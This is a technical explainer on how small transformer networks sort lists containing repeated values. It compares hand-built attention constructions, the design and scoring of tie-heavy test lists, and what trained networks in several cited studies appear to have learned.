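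A single attention head can compute all these values at once if every sequence begins with the same start token. The OV circuit converts attention to an entry a into a contribution of min(0, a − x) to the logit of each number x, and attention to the start token into a contribution of x. The QK circuit gives all entries equal attention, and gives the start token k + 0.5 times as much as a single entry. This requires the start token's attention score to be ln(k + 0.5) higher than an entry's, which is about 0.92 for place 2. For place 0 this difference is negative, so the start token gets less attention than an entry.

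For place 2 of [2, 2, 5], each entry gets 1/5.5 of the attention, or about 18 percent, and the start token gets about 45 percent. The logits of 2, 5 and 6 are 5/5.5, 6.5/5.5 and 6/5.5. Softmax also divides here, but this does no harm because all the competing logits come from the same head and share one divisor. In Awasthi and Gupta's construction, the signals for another copy and for the next number come from different heads. The division weakens only one of them, which is why their ε has to be so small.

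The division does reduce the margin between the correct number and the others. Before the division, fₖ is always at least 0.5 higher at the correct number than at any other. For the last place in a list of ten, the head divides this margin by 10 + 9.5, which leaves about 0.026. The network would need large weights in its OV circuit to turn such a small margin into a confident prediction.

### Giving every copy its own place

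Another way to sort by rank is to take each entry and work out where it belongs. The simplest version counts the smaller entries, so it sends both 2s in [2, 2, 5] to place 0. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) avoid this collision in *Thinking Like Transformers* by using the order of the input. Their paper introduced RASP, the programming language on which Zhou and colleagues based RASP-L. The structure of a RASP program gives an upper limit on the number of layers and heads a transformer needs for the task.

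Their sorting program calculates a place for each entry aᵢ:

place of aᵢ = number of entries smaller than aᵢ + number of equal entries earlier in the list

| Entry | Smaller entries | Equal entries earlier in the list | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| first 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| second 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

No two entries can get the same place, because when two entries are equal, the later one counts the earlier one. The program then moves each entry to its place. Without the second count, RASP would average the two 2s at place 0 and put a default value in place 1. With a default of 0, the output would be 2, 0, 5, even though 0 was not in the list.

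Counting takes one attention layer and a feedforward layer. They recover the count from the attention on the start token, just as the position rule gets g from the attention on the separator. The start token gets all of the attention from the first 2, half from the second 2 and a third from the 5, which gives counts of 0, 1 and 2. A second attention layer then moves the entries, because the model can attend by place only after the first layer has calculated the places. Weiss and colleagues find that the whole program needs two layers with one head each.

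The *Tracr* compiler can't turn this program into weights as it stands, because the condition for counting an entry combines several comparisons with "or" and "and", and an attention head has only one score for each pair of positions. If a head adds the scores of two comparisons to represent "or", a pair that meets both conditions scores 2 and a pair that meets only one scores 1. The head needs a large multiplier to keep attention away from pairs that score 0, but the same multiplier moves nearly all the attention from the 1s to the 2s. Counting requires equal attention to every selected entry, so the count would be wrong.

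The program library that DeepMind (2022) released for the compiler therefore contains two separate sorting programs. One is for lists without ties, and its description warns that it "only supports unique keys". (A key here is the number by which the program sorts an entry, not the key vector of an attention head.) It counts strictly smaller entries and has no way to separate equal ones. The other program first changes the keys so that no two are equal, and then runs the program for unique keys:

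new key = old key + c · i / L

Here i is the entry's position in the input, counted from zero, L is the maximum length of a list, and c is a constant. With c = 1 and L = 5, as in the library's own example, the keys for [2, 2, 5] are 2, 2.2 and 5.4. These have 0, 1 and 2 keys smaller than them, respectively, so each entry gets a different position in the output. The program moves the original numbers, not the keys, so the output is 2, 2, 5.

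The added amount must never lift a number above a larger one. It is always less than c, so the program is safe if c is no greater than the smallest difference between two unequal numbers. For whole numbers, c = 1 is safe. The library's description calls c the "minimum key value", which can lead to a wrong result if taken literally. For the list [4, 3], it would mean c = 3. With L = 2, the new keys are then 4 and 4.5, so the program leaves the list in the wrong order.

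The two sorting programs printed in the *Tracr* paper don't work as written. The one for lists with ties adds each entry's whole position to its key, instead of a small fraction of it. In [2, 1], the 2 is at position 0 and the 1 is at position 1, so both get a key of 2 and become tied. Both programs also count entries that are "smaller or equal". Every entry is equal to itself, so each count is one too high and each number lands one place too late. The code in the Tracr library has neither error.

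### What each solution requires

The solutions make different demands on a network:

| Solution | Attention layers | Position information | List length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining count from opposite marks | 2 | none beyond the causal mask | an upper limit |
| Position rule | 1 | output place | exact length |
| Rank rule | 1 | output place | not needed if the place is known |
| Rank with ties broken by input order | 2 | output place and input position | not needed in RASP; an upper limit in Tracr |

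Only the method of Awasthi and Gupta works without position embeddings, but it needs a second attention layer. The two solutions that need just one attention layer both use the output place.

The layer counts in the table are for these particular constructions, and other methods may need fewer. Weiss and colleagues note that one attention layer can count how often each number occurs in the list. A feedforward layer can then use the counts to work out the value at any place, at least if the vocabulary is limited. In [2, 2, 5], for example, the two 2s fill places 0 and 1, so place 2 must hold the 5. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the one-layer networks they trained sort this way.

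The format of the task affects the requirements too. Qi and Zhong point out that the rank rule also works on lists of varying length. They describe it for a network without a causal mask, which writes the number for place k at a position that is the same for every list length. In the format with a separator, the output starts later when the list is longer. If p is the position of the current token, counted from zero at the first entry, then

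k = p − n, and the number of empty places is n − k = 2n − p

For the first 2 in the output of [2, 2, 5], p is 4 and n is 3, so the next place is 1 and two places are still empty. If all lists have the same length, the position embedding alone determines both numbers. Otherwise, the network first has to find n, for instance from the position of the separator.

The position rule doesn't need this information until the feedforward layer, because it uses the number of empty places only in the final comparison. The rank rule needs the place earlier, to set how much attention goes to the start token. In the form Qi and Zhong describe, the rank rule would therefore need another layer to sort lists of varying length after a separator.

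The programs that break ties by input order can't be used directly with the separator format. DeepMind lists its two sorting programs among those that work only without a causal mask, since each entry has to be compared with the entire list. With a mask, [2, 2, 5] would still be sorted correctly because the smaller entries come first, but in [5, 2, 2] the 5 could not attend to the 2s after it, so it would count no smaller entries and get place 0. A network with a causal mask would have to calculate the ranks after the separator, where the whole list is visible.

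The solutions also differ in how much of them a network could learn from lists without ties. When every value occurs once, the marks in Awasthi and Gupta's construction cancel, because each number in the output has one copy in the input. The position rule's condition is always true, and the RASP program never finds an equal entry earlier in the list. In all three, the part that handles ties has no effect on the output, so training on distinct values doesn't reward a network for learning it.

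Qi and Zhong's rank rule has no separate case for ties. A network that learned it exactly from lists without repeated values would also sort [2, 2, 5] correctly.

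## How are tests with tied values built and scored?

Random lists often contain a tie, but seldom many copies of one value. If each entry in a ten-number list is drawn independently from 0 to 9, all ten are equal in only one list in a billion. Researchers therefore build special lists to test how a network handles ties. Different kinds of lists can expose different mistakes, and how serious those mistakes look depends on the scoring method.

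### Kinds of test list

The simplest test is a list in which one value appears twice and the others appear once, such as [6, 2, 9, 2, 4]. The output needs a second copy in only one place, so the list isolates the step where the successor rule fails. The repeated value should not be the largest. On [6, 2, 9, 9, 4], the successor rule correctly produces 2, 4, 6, 9, and then there is no larger number to write. A network that writes another 9 by default at that point would sort the list correctly by accident.

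At the other extreme, all entries are equal. Such a list tests whether the network can keep repeating a value without adding one that isn't in the list. A network that only repeats its last number passes, because it never has to move on to a larger value. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, found a network that turned six 3s into a 1 followed by five 3s. The restricted design of their networks makes it possible to extract what the networks have learned as Python code.

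Lists with only two values, such as five 0s and five 1s, test whether the network switches from one value to the other at the right place. As long as the output is in order and contains no other values, the position of the switch fully describes any error. A tester can vary the split from one 0 and nine 1s to nine 0s and one 1, or replace the 1s with 9s to widen the gap between the values. Awasthi and Gupta used similar lists in auxiliary training exercises. In one, the network had to complete a partial copy of a list that repeats a single number. In another, it had to output the rarer of two repeated numbers.

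Long runs of neighbouring values test whether the network can distinguish close numbers. Gatmiry and colleagues scrambled a run of n consecutive integers, filled the rest of the list with numbers from outside the run, and scored only the n − 1 predictions that lead from one member of the run to the next. Their lists have no ties, so they are a useful control. If a network can't sort 4, 5 and 6, its failure on [5, 4, 6, 4] may be unrelated to counting. Scoring only the relevant predictions would also suit ties, because missing the second copy of a single pair barely changes an average over all positions.

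Qi and Zhong combined several of these ideas in one generator. It chooses a set of allowed values, either a random selection from 0 to 9 or all values between two random endpoints, and draws every entry from that set. A small set produces many repeated values, and a set of consecutive values produces small gaps. They reported accuracy separately for 4,000 of these harder lists and 4,000 ordinary random lists.

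Awasthi and Gupta wanted to control the number of copies directly. They defined a family of lists called *rep(i, r)*, where i is the length of the list and r the number of copies. To make such a list:

1. Divide i by r and round down. Draw that many different values at random.
2. Put r copies of each value in the list.
3. If places remain, fill them with independent random draws from the whole range.

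For rep(10, 3), this gives three values with three copies each and one extra number, which may be a fourth copy of one of them. Awasthi and Gupta used r from 2 to 5 and found that networks trained with a suitable auxiliary exercise stayed accurate on these lists. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025), a sorting test for large language models, includes lists in which every item appears twice, as in rep(i, 2).

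Changing r also changes the gaps between different values. With 100 entries and values from 1 to 100, rep(100, 2) has 50 different values with an average gap of about 2, and rep(100, 5) has 20 with an average gap of almost 5. A difference in accuracy between the two could come from the extra copies or from the wider spacing.

For ten entries from 0 to 9, the table gives the number of different sorted lists of each kind and how often a random list is of that kind:

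| Kind of list | Sorted example | Sorted lists | Share of random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, other values distinct | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 90 | 1 in 61 |
| Five pairs, rep(10, 2) | 0, 0, 2, 2, 3, 3, 7, 7, 9, 9 | 252 | 1 in 350 |
| Exactly three neighbouring values | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 | 288 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Exactly two values | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 405 | 1 in 217,000 |
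| All equal | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

### Testing every list

For small tasks, a tester can try everything. The number of multisets of n entries from v possible values is

(n + v − 1)! / (n! · (v − 1)!)

If repeats are allowed and order is ignored, ten entries drawn from ten values can form 92,378 different lists, few enough to run through a small network. With the 51 values that Urdshals and Urdshals used, the number is about 75 billion.

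Multisets also differ in how many orders their entries can take, from one when all ten are equal to 3,628,800 when all ten are different. Counting every order, the 92,378 multisets give 10 billion possible inputs.

A tester needs to try only one order of a list if the network has a single attention layer and no position information, because its output then depends only on the last token and the token counts. With position embeddings or a second attention layer, the output may change with the order.

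Lee and colleagues chose a task small enough to test on every possible list. Each list has one to six entries drawn from five possible values, for a total of 19,530 lists. Five networks with different random starting weights each failed on 4 to 20 lists, although a network of the same design had scored 100 percent on a random test set. A random sample can easily miss so few failures. For example, a random sample of 2,000 lists would miss all 4 failures of the best network about 65 percent of the time, and all 20 failures of the worst about 12 percent of the time.

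Passing a test on random lists only puts an upper limit on how often a network fails. If a network sorts 4,000 random lists correctly, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,300. With the 100,000 lists per length that Awasthi and Gupta used, the limit is about 1 in 33,000. One of Qi and Zhong's networks passed all their initial tests but failed on two of a further million lists from their generator. These limits apply only to lists from the same source as the test lists. A network could fail on every list of ten equal numbers without noticeably lowering its accuracy on random lists.

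Instead of trying every list, researchers can sometimes use a solver, a program that searches for a solution to a set of logical conditions. Lee and colleagues translated their networks into logical conditions and used the solver to look for a list whose output was out of order or did not contain the same values as the input, each the same number of times. They accepted a counterexample only if the extracted Python program also got it wrong. The search slows quickly as inputs get longer. On a counting task, it took about 100 minutes for inputs of seven tokens and had not finished after eight hours for inputs of eight tokens.

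### Why zeros and ones are not enough

A much smaller test is sufficient for a comparator network, which is a fixed series of steps and not a neural network. Each step compares the entries at two given places and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. A comparator network that sorts correctly is usually called a sorting network. The *0-1 principle*, which Donald Knuth covers in *The Art of Computer Programming*, states that if a comparator network sorts every list of zeros and ones of a given length, it sorts every list of that length. For ten entries, that means 1,024 tests.

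For example, a faulty comparator network for three entries might compare only places 1 and 2, then places 2 and 3. It turns [3, 2, 1] into [2, 1, 3]. Replacing every number above 1 with a 1 and every other number with a 0 changes the input to [1, 1, 0]. The network turns this into [1, 0, 1], the same result as applying the replacement to the earlier output.

This always happens because replacing numbers in this way never reverses the order of two entries, so each step gives the same result whether the replacement comes before or after it. If a comparator network ever puts a larger number ahead of a smaller one, a cutoff between the two gives a list of zeros and ones that the network also fails to sort.

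The same argument shows that a comparator network that sorts all lists of different numbers also sorts lists with ties. Replacing 2 with 1 and 3 with 4 turns [3, 1, 2] into [4, 1, 1]. A comparator network that turns the original list into 1, 2, 3 must therefore turn the new one into 1, 1, 4. It also can't drop or add a copy, since it only moves entries.

A transformer doesn't have these properties. It has a separate learned vector for every number, and a test with zeros and ones doesn't use the vectors for 2 to 9. Its output for [4, 1, 1] therefore doesn't have to match its output for [3, 1, 2] after the replacement. The successor rule, for example, sorts [3, 1, 2] but fails on [4, 1, 1].

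Lists with two different values are good for finding a transformer's sorting errors, but a transformer that sorts all of them correctly may still fail on lists with three. For example, a network could write the smallest number as often as it occurs and then fill the remaining places with the largest. It would correctly sort every list with one or two different values, but would turn [3, 1, 2] into 1, 3, 3.

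### Classes of error

An output can contain the wrong entries in five ways:

- **Lost copy:** a value occurs less often in the output than in the input.
- **Extra copy:** a value from the input occurs too often in the output.
- **Absent value:** the output contains a value that the input doesn't.
- **Early stop:** the output ends before it has as many numbers as the input.
- **Run-on:** the output continues after it has as many numbers as the input.

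These errors often occur together. If the correct output is 2, 5, 5, 7, then 2, 5, 7, 7 has a lost 5 and an extra 7, while 2, 5, 6, 7 has a lost 5 and a 6 that is absent from the input. An output that stops early at 2, 5, 5 has lost the 7.

A network can stop early or run on only if it ends its own output. The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues have no token for ending the output, so the tester decides how many numbers to read. Large language models end their own output, and Herbold's scoring deducts points if a list lacks a closing bracket or contains an ellipsis.

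The combinations follow from simple arithmetic. For each value v, let m(v) be its multiplicity in the input and o(v) the number of times it occurs in the output. The difference o(v) − m(v) is positive if the output has surplus copies and negative if copies are missing. Adding up the differences for all values gives

surplus tokens − missing tokens = output length − input length

If the output has the right length, the right-hand side is zero, so there are as many surplus tokens as missing ones. For every missing copy, the output therefore contains either an extra copy of another value or a value that was not in the input.

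*Framework of Thoughts* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a language model to repair a badly sorted list. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the input has 16 numbers and the faulty output has 23. Nine of the output's numbers are surplus copies (of 0, 4 and 9), while the value 2 occurs two times too few, which accounts for the net difference of seven. All 23 numbers are in order, so the output would pass a test that checked only order.

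### Scoring a wrong output

Suppose the correct output is 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. A network that follows the successor rule skips the second 1, and we can assume that it fills the last place with another 9. The table compares this output with two others that are also wrong:

| Output | Right places | Edit distance | Multiset difference | Neighbours out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9 | 2 of 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
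| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 9 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 7, 9 | 8 of 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Sequence accuracy, the share of lists sorted without error, gives all three outputs the same score. It is the right measure of whether a network can sort, but it doesn't distinguish an output missing one copy of a repeated value from complete nonsense.

Per-token accuracy is the share of positions that hold the right number. The successor rule scores only 20 percent here, because one lost copy shifts everything after it. Other mistakes hardly lower this score. On a different task, ranking values by how often they occur, Lee and colleagues had a network that reached 83 percent per-token accuracy but got only 16 percent of complete answers right. They also note that per-token accuracy gives long lists more weight, because it counts positions rather than lists.

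Awasthi and Gupta report edit distance alongside sequence accuracy. Edit distance is usually the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the output into the correct list. Inserting a 1 and deleting a 9 corrects the successor rule's output. The shift in between does not add to the distance, so edit distance measures a lost copy more fairly than per-token accuracy does.

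The multiset difference is the sum, over all values, of the difference between the number of copies in the input and the number in the output. It ignores order, so it is zero for the output with 8 and 7 swapped. In *Graph of Thoughts*, Besta, Blach and colleagues (2023) add it to the number of neighbouring pairs out of order and use the total as an error score for lists of digits with repeats. When the output has the right length, this total counts each wrong entry twice, once as a surplus token and once as a missing one.

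Herbold scores order and faithfulness to the input separately. The order score is 1 minus the average of two shares, the share of all pairs that are out of order and the share of neighbouring pairs that are out of order. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average of the surplus and missing items, each as a share of the input length. If the output is a valid list, its final score is the average of the order and faithfulness scores. The successor rule's output gets 1 for order and 0.9 for faithfulness, which average to 0.95.

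This average is lenient on ties. If every item in a list appears twice and a model writes each item only once, the order score is 1. The faithfulness score is 0.75, because half the items are missing and none are surplus. The average is therefore 0.875, even though the model failed on every tie. The order score can also mislead by itself. Herbold found that for some models it rose with list length while faithfulness fell sharply, because the models were writing sorted lists that no longer matched the input.

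### Correct prefixes and free generation

Per-token accuracy also depends on the input the network receives during testing. In free generation, the network continues from its own output. A tester can instead supply the correct numbers up to each position, as in training, and have the network predict only the next one.

With correct prefixes, the successor rule gets nine of ten places right on the list above, compared with two of ten in free generation. Its only error comes after the first 1, where it gives 2 instead of a second 1. The tester then supplies the missing 1, and the rule correctly continues with 2, 3, 4 and so on.

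A network with the opposite fault, which finds the smallest number and then only repeats the previous number, can get the same score. With five 0s and five 1s, it is wrong only where the output should change from 0 to 1. After that place, the correct prefix ends in a 1, which the network repeats, so it gets 90 percent of the places right. In free generation, it writes ten 0s and gets 50 percent.

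Sequence accuracy is the same whether the network gets the correct prefix at each step or continues from its own output, as long as it always outputs its most probable token, as Awasthi and Gupta's did in testing. The network's output matches the correct prefix until its first mistake, so both methods find that mistake at the same place. After that, only letting the network continue from its own output shows whether it recovers, skips further copies of a value or gets stuck on one number.

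Networks without a causal mask, such as the sorting networks of Lee and colleagues, fill all the places at once. They don't receive a prefix, so the two ways of testing are the same for them.

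## What do networks trained on repeated values learn?

Small networks can learn to sort lists with ties almost perfectly. Qi and Zhong trained two kinds of network on such lists, and the kind without access to the number written just before did better, despite having the harder task. Without that number, it could not use the successor rule. The other kind had access to the number and seems to have learned part of the rule, even though the rule gives wrong answers on lists with ties.

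### Two ways of writing the output

Both networks have the same design as the one Qi and Zhong trained on lists without repeated numbers: a single attention layer with one head, no feedforward layer, and vectors of length 56. The two networks are trained on lists of numbers from 0 to 9, any of which can repeat.

The causal network uses the format with a separator and adds a start token, so the sequence for a list of ten numbers has 22 tokens.

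The bidirectional network has no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other. Its input is a start token, one to ten unsorted numbers, an end token, and padding to a total of 12 tokens. It predicts the whole sorted list at once, with one prediction at the position of each unsorted number. For the input 7, 2, 7, it should predict 2 at the first number's position and 7 at the other two.

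Qi and Zhong expected the causal network to do better. Its lists always have ten numbers, and it can use its earlier output to find the next number. The bidirectional network has to handle ten different lengths and never receives any of its own output.

### Training on harder lists

At first, Qi and Zhong drew the numbers in the training lists uniformly from 0 to 9. The resulting causal network did poorly on lists with many copies of the same number, especially if the numbers were close in value, as in a list of five 0s and five 1s. Near the middle of the output, where the list should change from 0s to 1s, it often wrote one digit in place of the other.

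Uniform sampling hardly ever produces such lists. Qi and Zhong trained their networks on 5,000 to 10,000 batches of 1,024 lists. Even 10,000 batches of uniform lists would include only about 47 lists with exactly two different numbers. The chance that they would include a list of five 0s and five 1s is less than one in four.

They therefore switched to their generator of harder lists, which draws every entry from a chosen set of allowed values. Two times out of three, it chooses the set like this:

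1. Draw a probability p uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Include each number from 0 to 9 with probability p.
3. If the set is empty, start again.

Otherwise, it draws two random numbers and allows everything from the smaller to the larger.

Drawing a new p for each list makes small sets common, because all sizes from one to ten are then equally likely. If p were fixed at 0.5, about two-thirds of the sets would have four, five or six members. Across both methods, about 13 percent of the generator's ten-number lists contain exactly two different values, and another 10 percent contain only one. A list of five 0s and five 1s comes up about once in 500 lists, compared with once in 40 million under uniform sampling.

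### Results and failed lists

After training on about 9,000 batches from the generator, the causal network had a mean loss of 0.015. It sorted 98.6 percent of 4,000 random lists and 96.8 percent of 4,000 lists from the generator.

The bidirectional network reached a loss of 0.0003 after 5,000 batches and made no errors in the first tests. Qi and Zhong then tried a million more lists from the generator and found two that it sorted incorrectly. The table shows these two failures and two examples of the causal network's failures, with the wrong entry in bold:

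| Network | Input | Output | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional | 9, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0, **5**, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | lost copy of 9, absent value 5 |
| Bidirectional | 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8 | 8, **9**, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | lost copy of 8, extra copy of 9 |
| Causal | 1, 9, 9, 9, 1, 9, 1, 1, 9, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, **8**, 9, 9, 9, 9 | lost copy of 9, absent value 8 |
| Causal | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, **8**, 9, 9, 9 | lost copy of 9, extra copy of 8 |

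Each of the four inputs contains two different values, and each output has one error, always next to the switch from the smaller value to the larger one. When the two values are 8 and 9, the bidirectional network switches one place too early and the causal network one place too late. When the values are far apart, the networks output a number between the two values that isn't in the list. Qi and Zhong note that the causal network nearly got the list of 1s and 9s right, since the logit of 9 was also high.

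They suggest that more training lists with exactly two values would probably remove the bidirectional network's errors. The generator already produces many such lists, but lists that split unevenly between the two values are rarer. Only about 27 of the network's 5 million training lists had one 0 and seven 9s.

Qi and Zhong also tried clipping the loss of each prediction at 0.02 so that the causal network would do well on all lists instead of perfecting its answers on some. This raised accuracy to 99.5 percent on random lists and 97.1 percent on the generator's lists. A causal network with vectors of length 300 was already about 99.9 percent accurate, and they found no errors when they added clipping. They weren't sure whether clipping had helped or they had been lucky.

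### The bidirectional network follows the rank rule

The rank rule determines the number at each output position directly from the whole list. Qi and Zhong found the parts of this rule in the weights of the bidirectional network.

When the network attends to a 5, its OV circuit raises the logit of 5 most, but it also changes the logits of other numbers, which fall off in roughly straight lines on either side. Every number produces a curve with the same slopes, peaking at the number itself. In the exact rule, the curve for 5 is flat up to 5 and then falls, which differs from the network's curve by a straight line. If this line is the same for every token, a constant bias can cancel it, because attention weights add up to 1 and the head's output therefore always contains exactly one copy of the line.

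The QK circuit provides the other part. For most output places, the head attends almost equally to all numbers from 0 to 8, regardless of the number at the current position. The start token raises the logits of larger numbers, and its share of attention grows with the output place. The ratio of its attention to that on an ordinary number rises almost linearly, as the rule requires.

Qi and Zhong found two exceptions. At the first output place, the head attends more to small numbers, so it seems to search for the minimum directly. The head also attends less to 9s than to other numbers. One possible reason is that a 9 contributes nothing to the comparison between the numbers from 0 to 9 in the exact rule, so leaving it out does no harm. Another is that the curve for 9 rises all the way, like the curve for the start token, so the network can partly replace one with the other. Both lists that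 the bidirectional network got wrong consist mostly of 9s, which may be connected to this exception.

The rank rule also explains why the errors occur next to the switch. Suppose a list contains only two values, with c copies of the smaller one. Between these two values, the slope of the rule's function for place k is k + 0.5 − c. The slope is −0.5 at the last place for the smaller value (k = c − 1) and +0.5 at the first place for the larger value (k = c). It is steeper at every other place, so a small error in the network's curves is most likely to matter at these two.

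In the list with one 0 and seven 9s, the 5 appears where the first 9 should be. At that position, the function equals 0 at 0, 2.5 at 5 and 4.5 at 9. It rises so gently that a slight bend in the learned curves could move its highest point to 5. A head that only copies numbers from the list would be unlikely to produce this error, since the list contains no 5.

### The causal network may combine two rules

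Qi and Zhong think the causal network mixes the rank rule and a successor rule refined with position information, but they aren't certain. Their main evidence is the QK table. When both the current number and the number it attends to are between 0 and 4, attention is fairly even, as in the rank rule. When both are between 5 and 9, the table looks more like the triangular one from the network trained on distinct numbers, in which the head attends to larger numbers and favours the closest.

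The table also changed during training in a way that fits this explanation. The triangular pattern appeared early. Later, the table began to shift towards even attention, somewhat in the rows for the smallest numbers but little in the rows for larger ones. Qi and Zhong suggest that the successor rule is easier to start learning but hard to adapt to ties. The bidirectional network can't start with this rule, because the number at its current position comes from the unsorted list and gives no information about the previous output.

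The failed lists fit the mixture better than they fit the plain successor rule. In the list of 8s and 9s, the successor rule would give 9 after the first 8, but the network wrote one 8 too many. The 8 in the list of 1s and 9s looks like an error of the rank rule, because 8 was not in the input. But two chosen examples can't show how often the network makes each kind of error.

### Removing the last number from the query

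Qi and Zhong also trained a version of the causal network whose head used the same query vector regardless of the number just written. The loss fell to about 0.0003, a fiftieth of its earlier value, and accuracy was 100 percent. This network's OV circuit had peaked curves like those of the bidirectional network. The separator, which is always at the same position in this format, had a role similar to that of the start token.

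The original network had enough capacity to avoid its errors. A normal attention head can also produce a constant query, by setting its query weights to zero and using only its bias, but training didn't find this better solution. Making the last number available to the query apparently led training towards a worse one.

The change removed more than the last number, however. In the code that Qi and Zhong give, the query is the same at every position, so it doesn't contain the output place either. The network must get the place in some other way, most likely from the position embedding, which remains in the vector that the unembedding converts into logits. This would be enough for the rank rule. If the head averages min(0, a − x) over the ten entries a of the list, the position embedding for place k only has to add

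(k + 0.5) · x / 10

to the logit of each number x. The sum is one-tenth of the rank rule's function and has its maximum at the same number.

The last number also remained in the vector at the current position, so it could affect the logits without going through attention. The experiment therefore shows that using this number in the query can do harm, but not that the original network was mixing two rules. Qi and Zhong report only one result for each version, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

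### Sorting by counting each value

Weiss and colleagues found a different solution in networks that also lacked a causal mask. They trained the networks on lists of up to 100 numbers drawn uniformly from 100 possible values. Repeated values were common, because a list of 50 numbers drawn this way has about 40 different values on average.

Their hand-written sorting program needs two attention layers, so they tested whether trained networks also need two. Networks with two layers of one head each had an average accuracy of 99.8 percent. Accuracy was 99.0 percent with only one layer, and 99.9 percent with one layer that had two heads and longer vectors. Removing a layer lowered accuracy far more on most of the other tasks. For example, accuracy at reversing a sequence fell from 99.9 to 23.1 percent.

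The one-layer sorting networks spread their attention fairly evenly over the list. Weiss and colleagues concluded that the networks were in effect using bucket sort. This method has a bucket for each range of values, puts every entry into its bucket, and then empties the buckets in order. If each possible value has its own bucket, all the method needs to know is how many entries each bucket holds. For the list 7, 3, 7, 3, 3, the steps are:

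| Value | Copies | Entries no larger than this value | Output places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3, 4 |

Ties need no special treatment because a repeated value fills several places in the sorted list. One attention layer and a feedforward layer are enough for this method if the number of possible values is limited.

The evidence for bucket sort is weaker than the evidence for the rank rule in Qi and Zhong's network. Attention spread evenly across entries fits both methods, and Weiss and colleagues didn't examine what the feedforward layer computed. The two methods are also closely related, because both output the smallest value with at least k + 1 entries no larger than it. Qi and Zhong's network has no feedforward layer, so it has to find this value by adding up curves.

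An accuracy of 99.0 percent may also sound better than it is. Where Weiss and colleagues explain how they measured accuracy, it is the percentage of output tokens that are correct. A network with 99.0 percent accuracy by that measure makes about one error for every two lists of 50 numbers.

A two-layer network learned the hand-written program when training added a penalty for attention that differed from the program's. This network got 99.0 percent of tokens right with 52 possible values. Networks trained without the penalty didn't develop the program's attention pattern.

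### Items that tie on one feature

In all the lists so far, tied entries were identical. In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, Li and McClelland (2022) used items with a shape, a colour and a texture, so two items could tie on one feature and differ on another. Each feature had five possible values, which gives 125 combinations.

In the main sorting task, a causal network had to order the items by shape, then colour, then texture. In a related grouping task, it had to sort only by shape and keep items of the same shape in their original order. Each item came with a numeric label that showed its place in the input order. The labels were random but always increasing. The network had to output each item with its label.

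Li and McClelland trained the networks on lists of 5 to 25 items. The table shows accuracy on the main sorting task for lists of 26 to 50 items, with the correct output so far supplied at each step:

| Network | Item features correct | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 76.5% | 51.8% |
| One layer, two heads | 91.0% | 78.0% |
| Two layers, one head each | 99.6% | 98.4% |

The one-layer networks mostly failed in the middle of the list. They could learn that an item with the lowest possible value on every feature always comes first and that one with the highest always comes last. By contrast, one layer with one head was enough to copy or reverse a list.

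In the two-layer networks, the layers seemed to have different roles. The first layer attended from the current item mainly to items of the same shape in the unsorted list. The second layer attended almost only to the item that should come next. Networks trained on the grouping task had similar attention patterns.

As the output neared the end of a shape group, the first layer also gave more attention to the token that separates the input from the output. The increase was about the same for early and late groups. It could signal how much of the current group is left, but Li and McClelland didn't test whether these networks used it that way.

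Items that tie on one feature can still differ on another, so they pose a different problem from identical numbers. After writing a red square, a network can find the next item by looking for the next larger combination of shape, colour and texture. This is the successor rule applied to all three features together, and it works as long as no two items are identical. Li and McClelland don't state whether the same item could occur twice in a list. If they drew the items independently, about 92 percent of the 25-item lists would contain an identical pair. Their results show that a network can sort tied items, but the paper doesn't separately report how well it sorts identical ones.

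### Turning trained networks into programs

Qi and Zhong worked out their networks' rules by reading tables of weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues automated much of this work in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). Their method rewrites a trained transformer as a long program that gives essentially the same output. It then removes every line that has little effect and replaces tables of weights with simple operations where possible. Huang and colleagues count the extraction as successful if the shortened program makes exactly the same predictions as the network on at least 90 percent of inputs.

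The training lists for sorting contained no repeated numbers. The extracted program has five lines and follows the successor rule. One line gives the most attention to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and a later line picks the number with the largest share of attention. Training was repeated with ten sets of random starting weights. All ten networks also sorted lists two to three times as long as those in training. Extraction succeeded for all ten and yielded two different programs, which closely resembled each other.

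Unlike Qi and Zhong's networks, this one learned to write a token that ends the output. When the list contains no number larger than the one just written, the network's attention spreads out, and the program uses this as the signal to stop. On [3, 1, 1, 2], it should therefore write 1, 2, 3 and stop without writing the second 1, although Huang and colleagues didn't test lists with ties.

They did allow repeats in other tasks, such as finding the most frequent letter in a string. The program they extracted for this task has three lines. It spreads attention evenly over the string to get each letter's share, then outputs the letter with the largest share. The method found this program in all ten networks they trained with different starting weights. It also found an equivalent program in a four-layer network whose full translation had more than 16 million lines. So networks can learn the kind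 of counting that bucket sort needs. But in a copying task with freely repeated symbols, even their best network failed on longer inputs, and they couldn't extract a program from it.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted a transformer during training so that the finished network would translate directly into Python code. Some of its heads attend to only one matching token, the closest if there are several, so they can find a 4 in the list but can't count the 4s. Other heads add up all matches, so they can count copies. Their tasks include sorting and several others taken from Weiss and colleagues.

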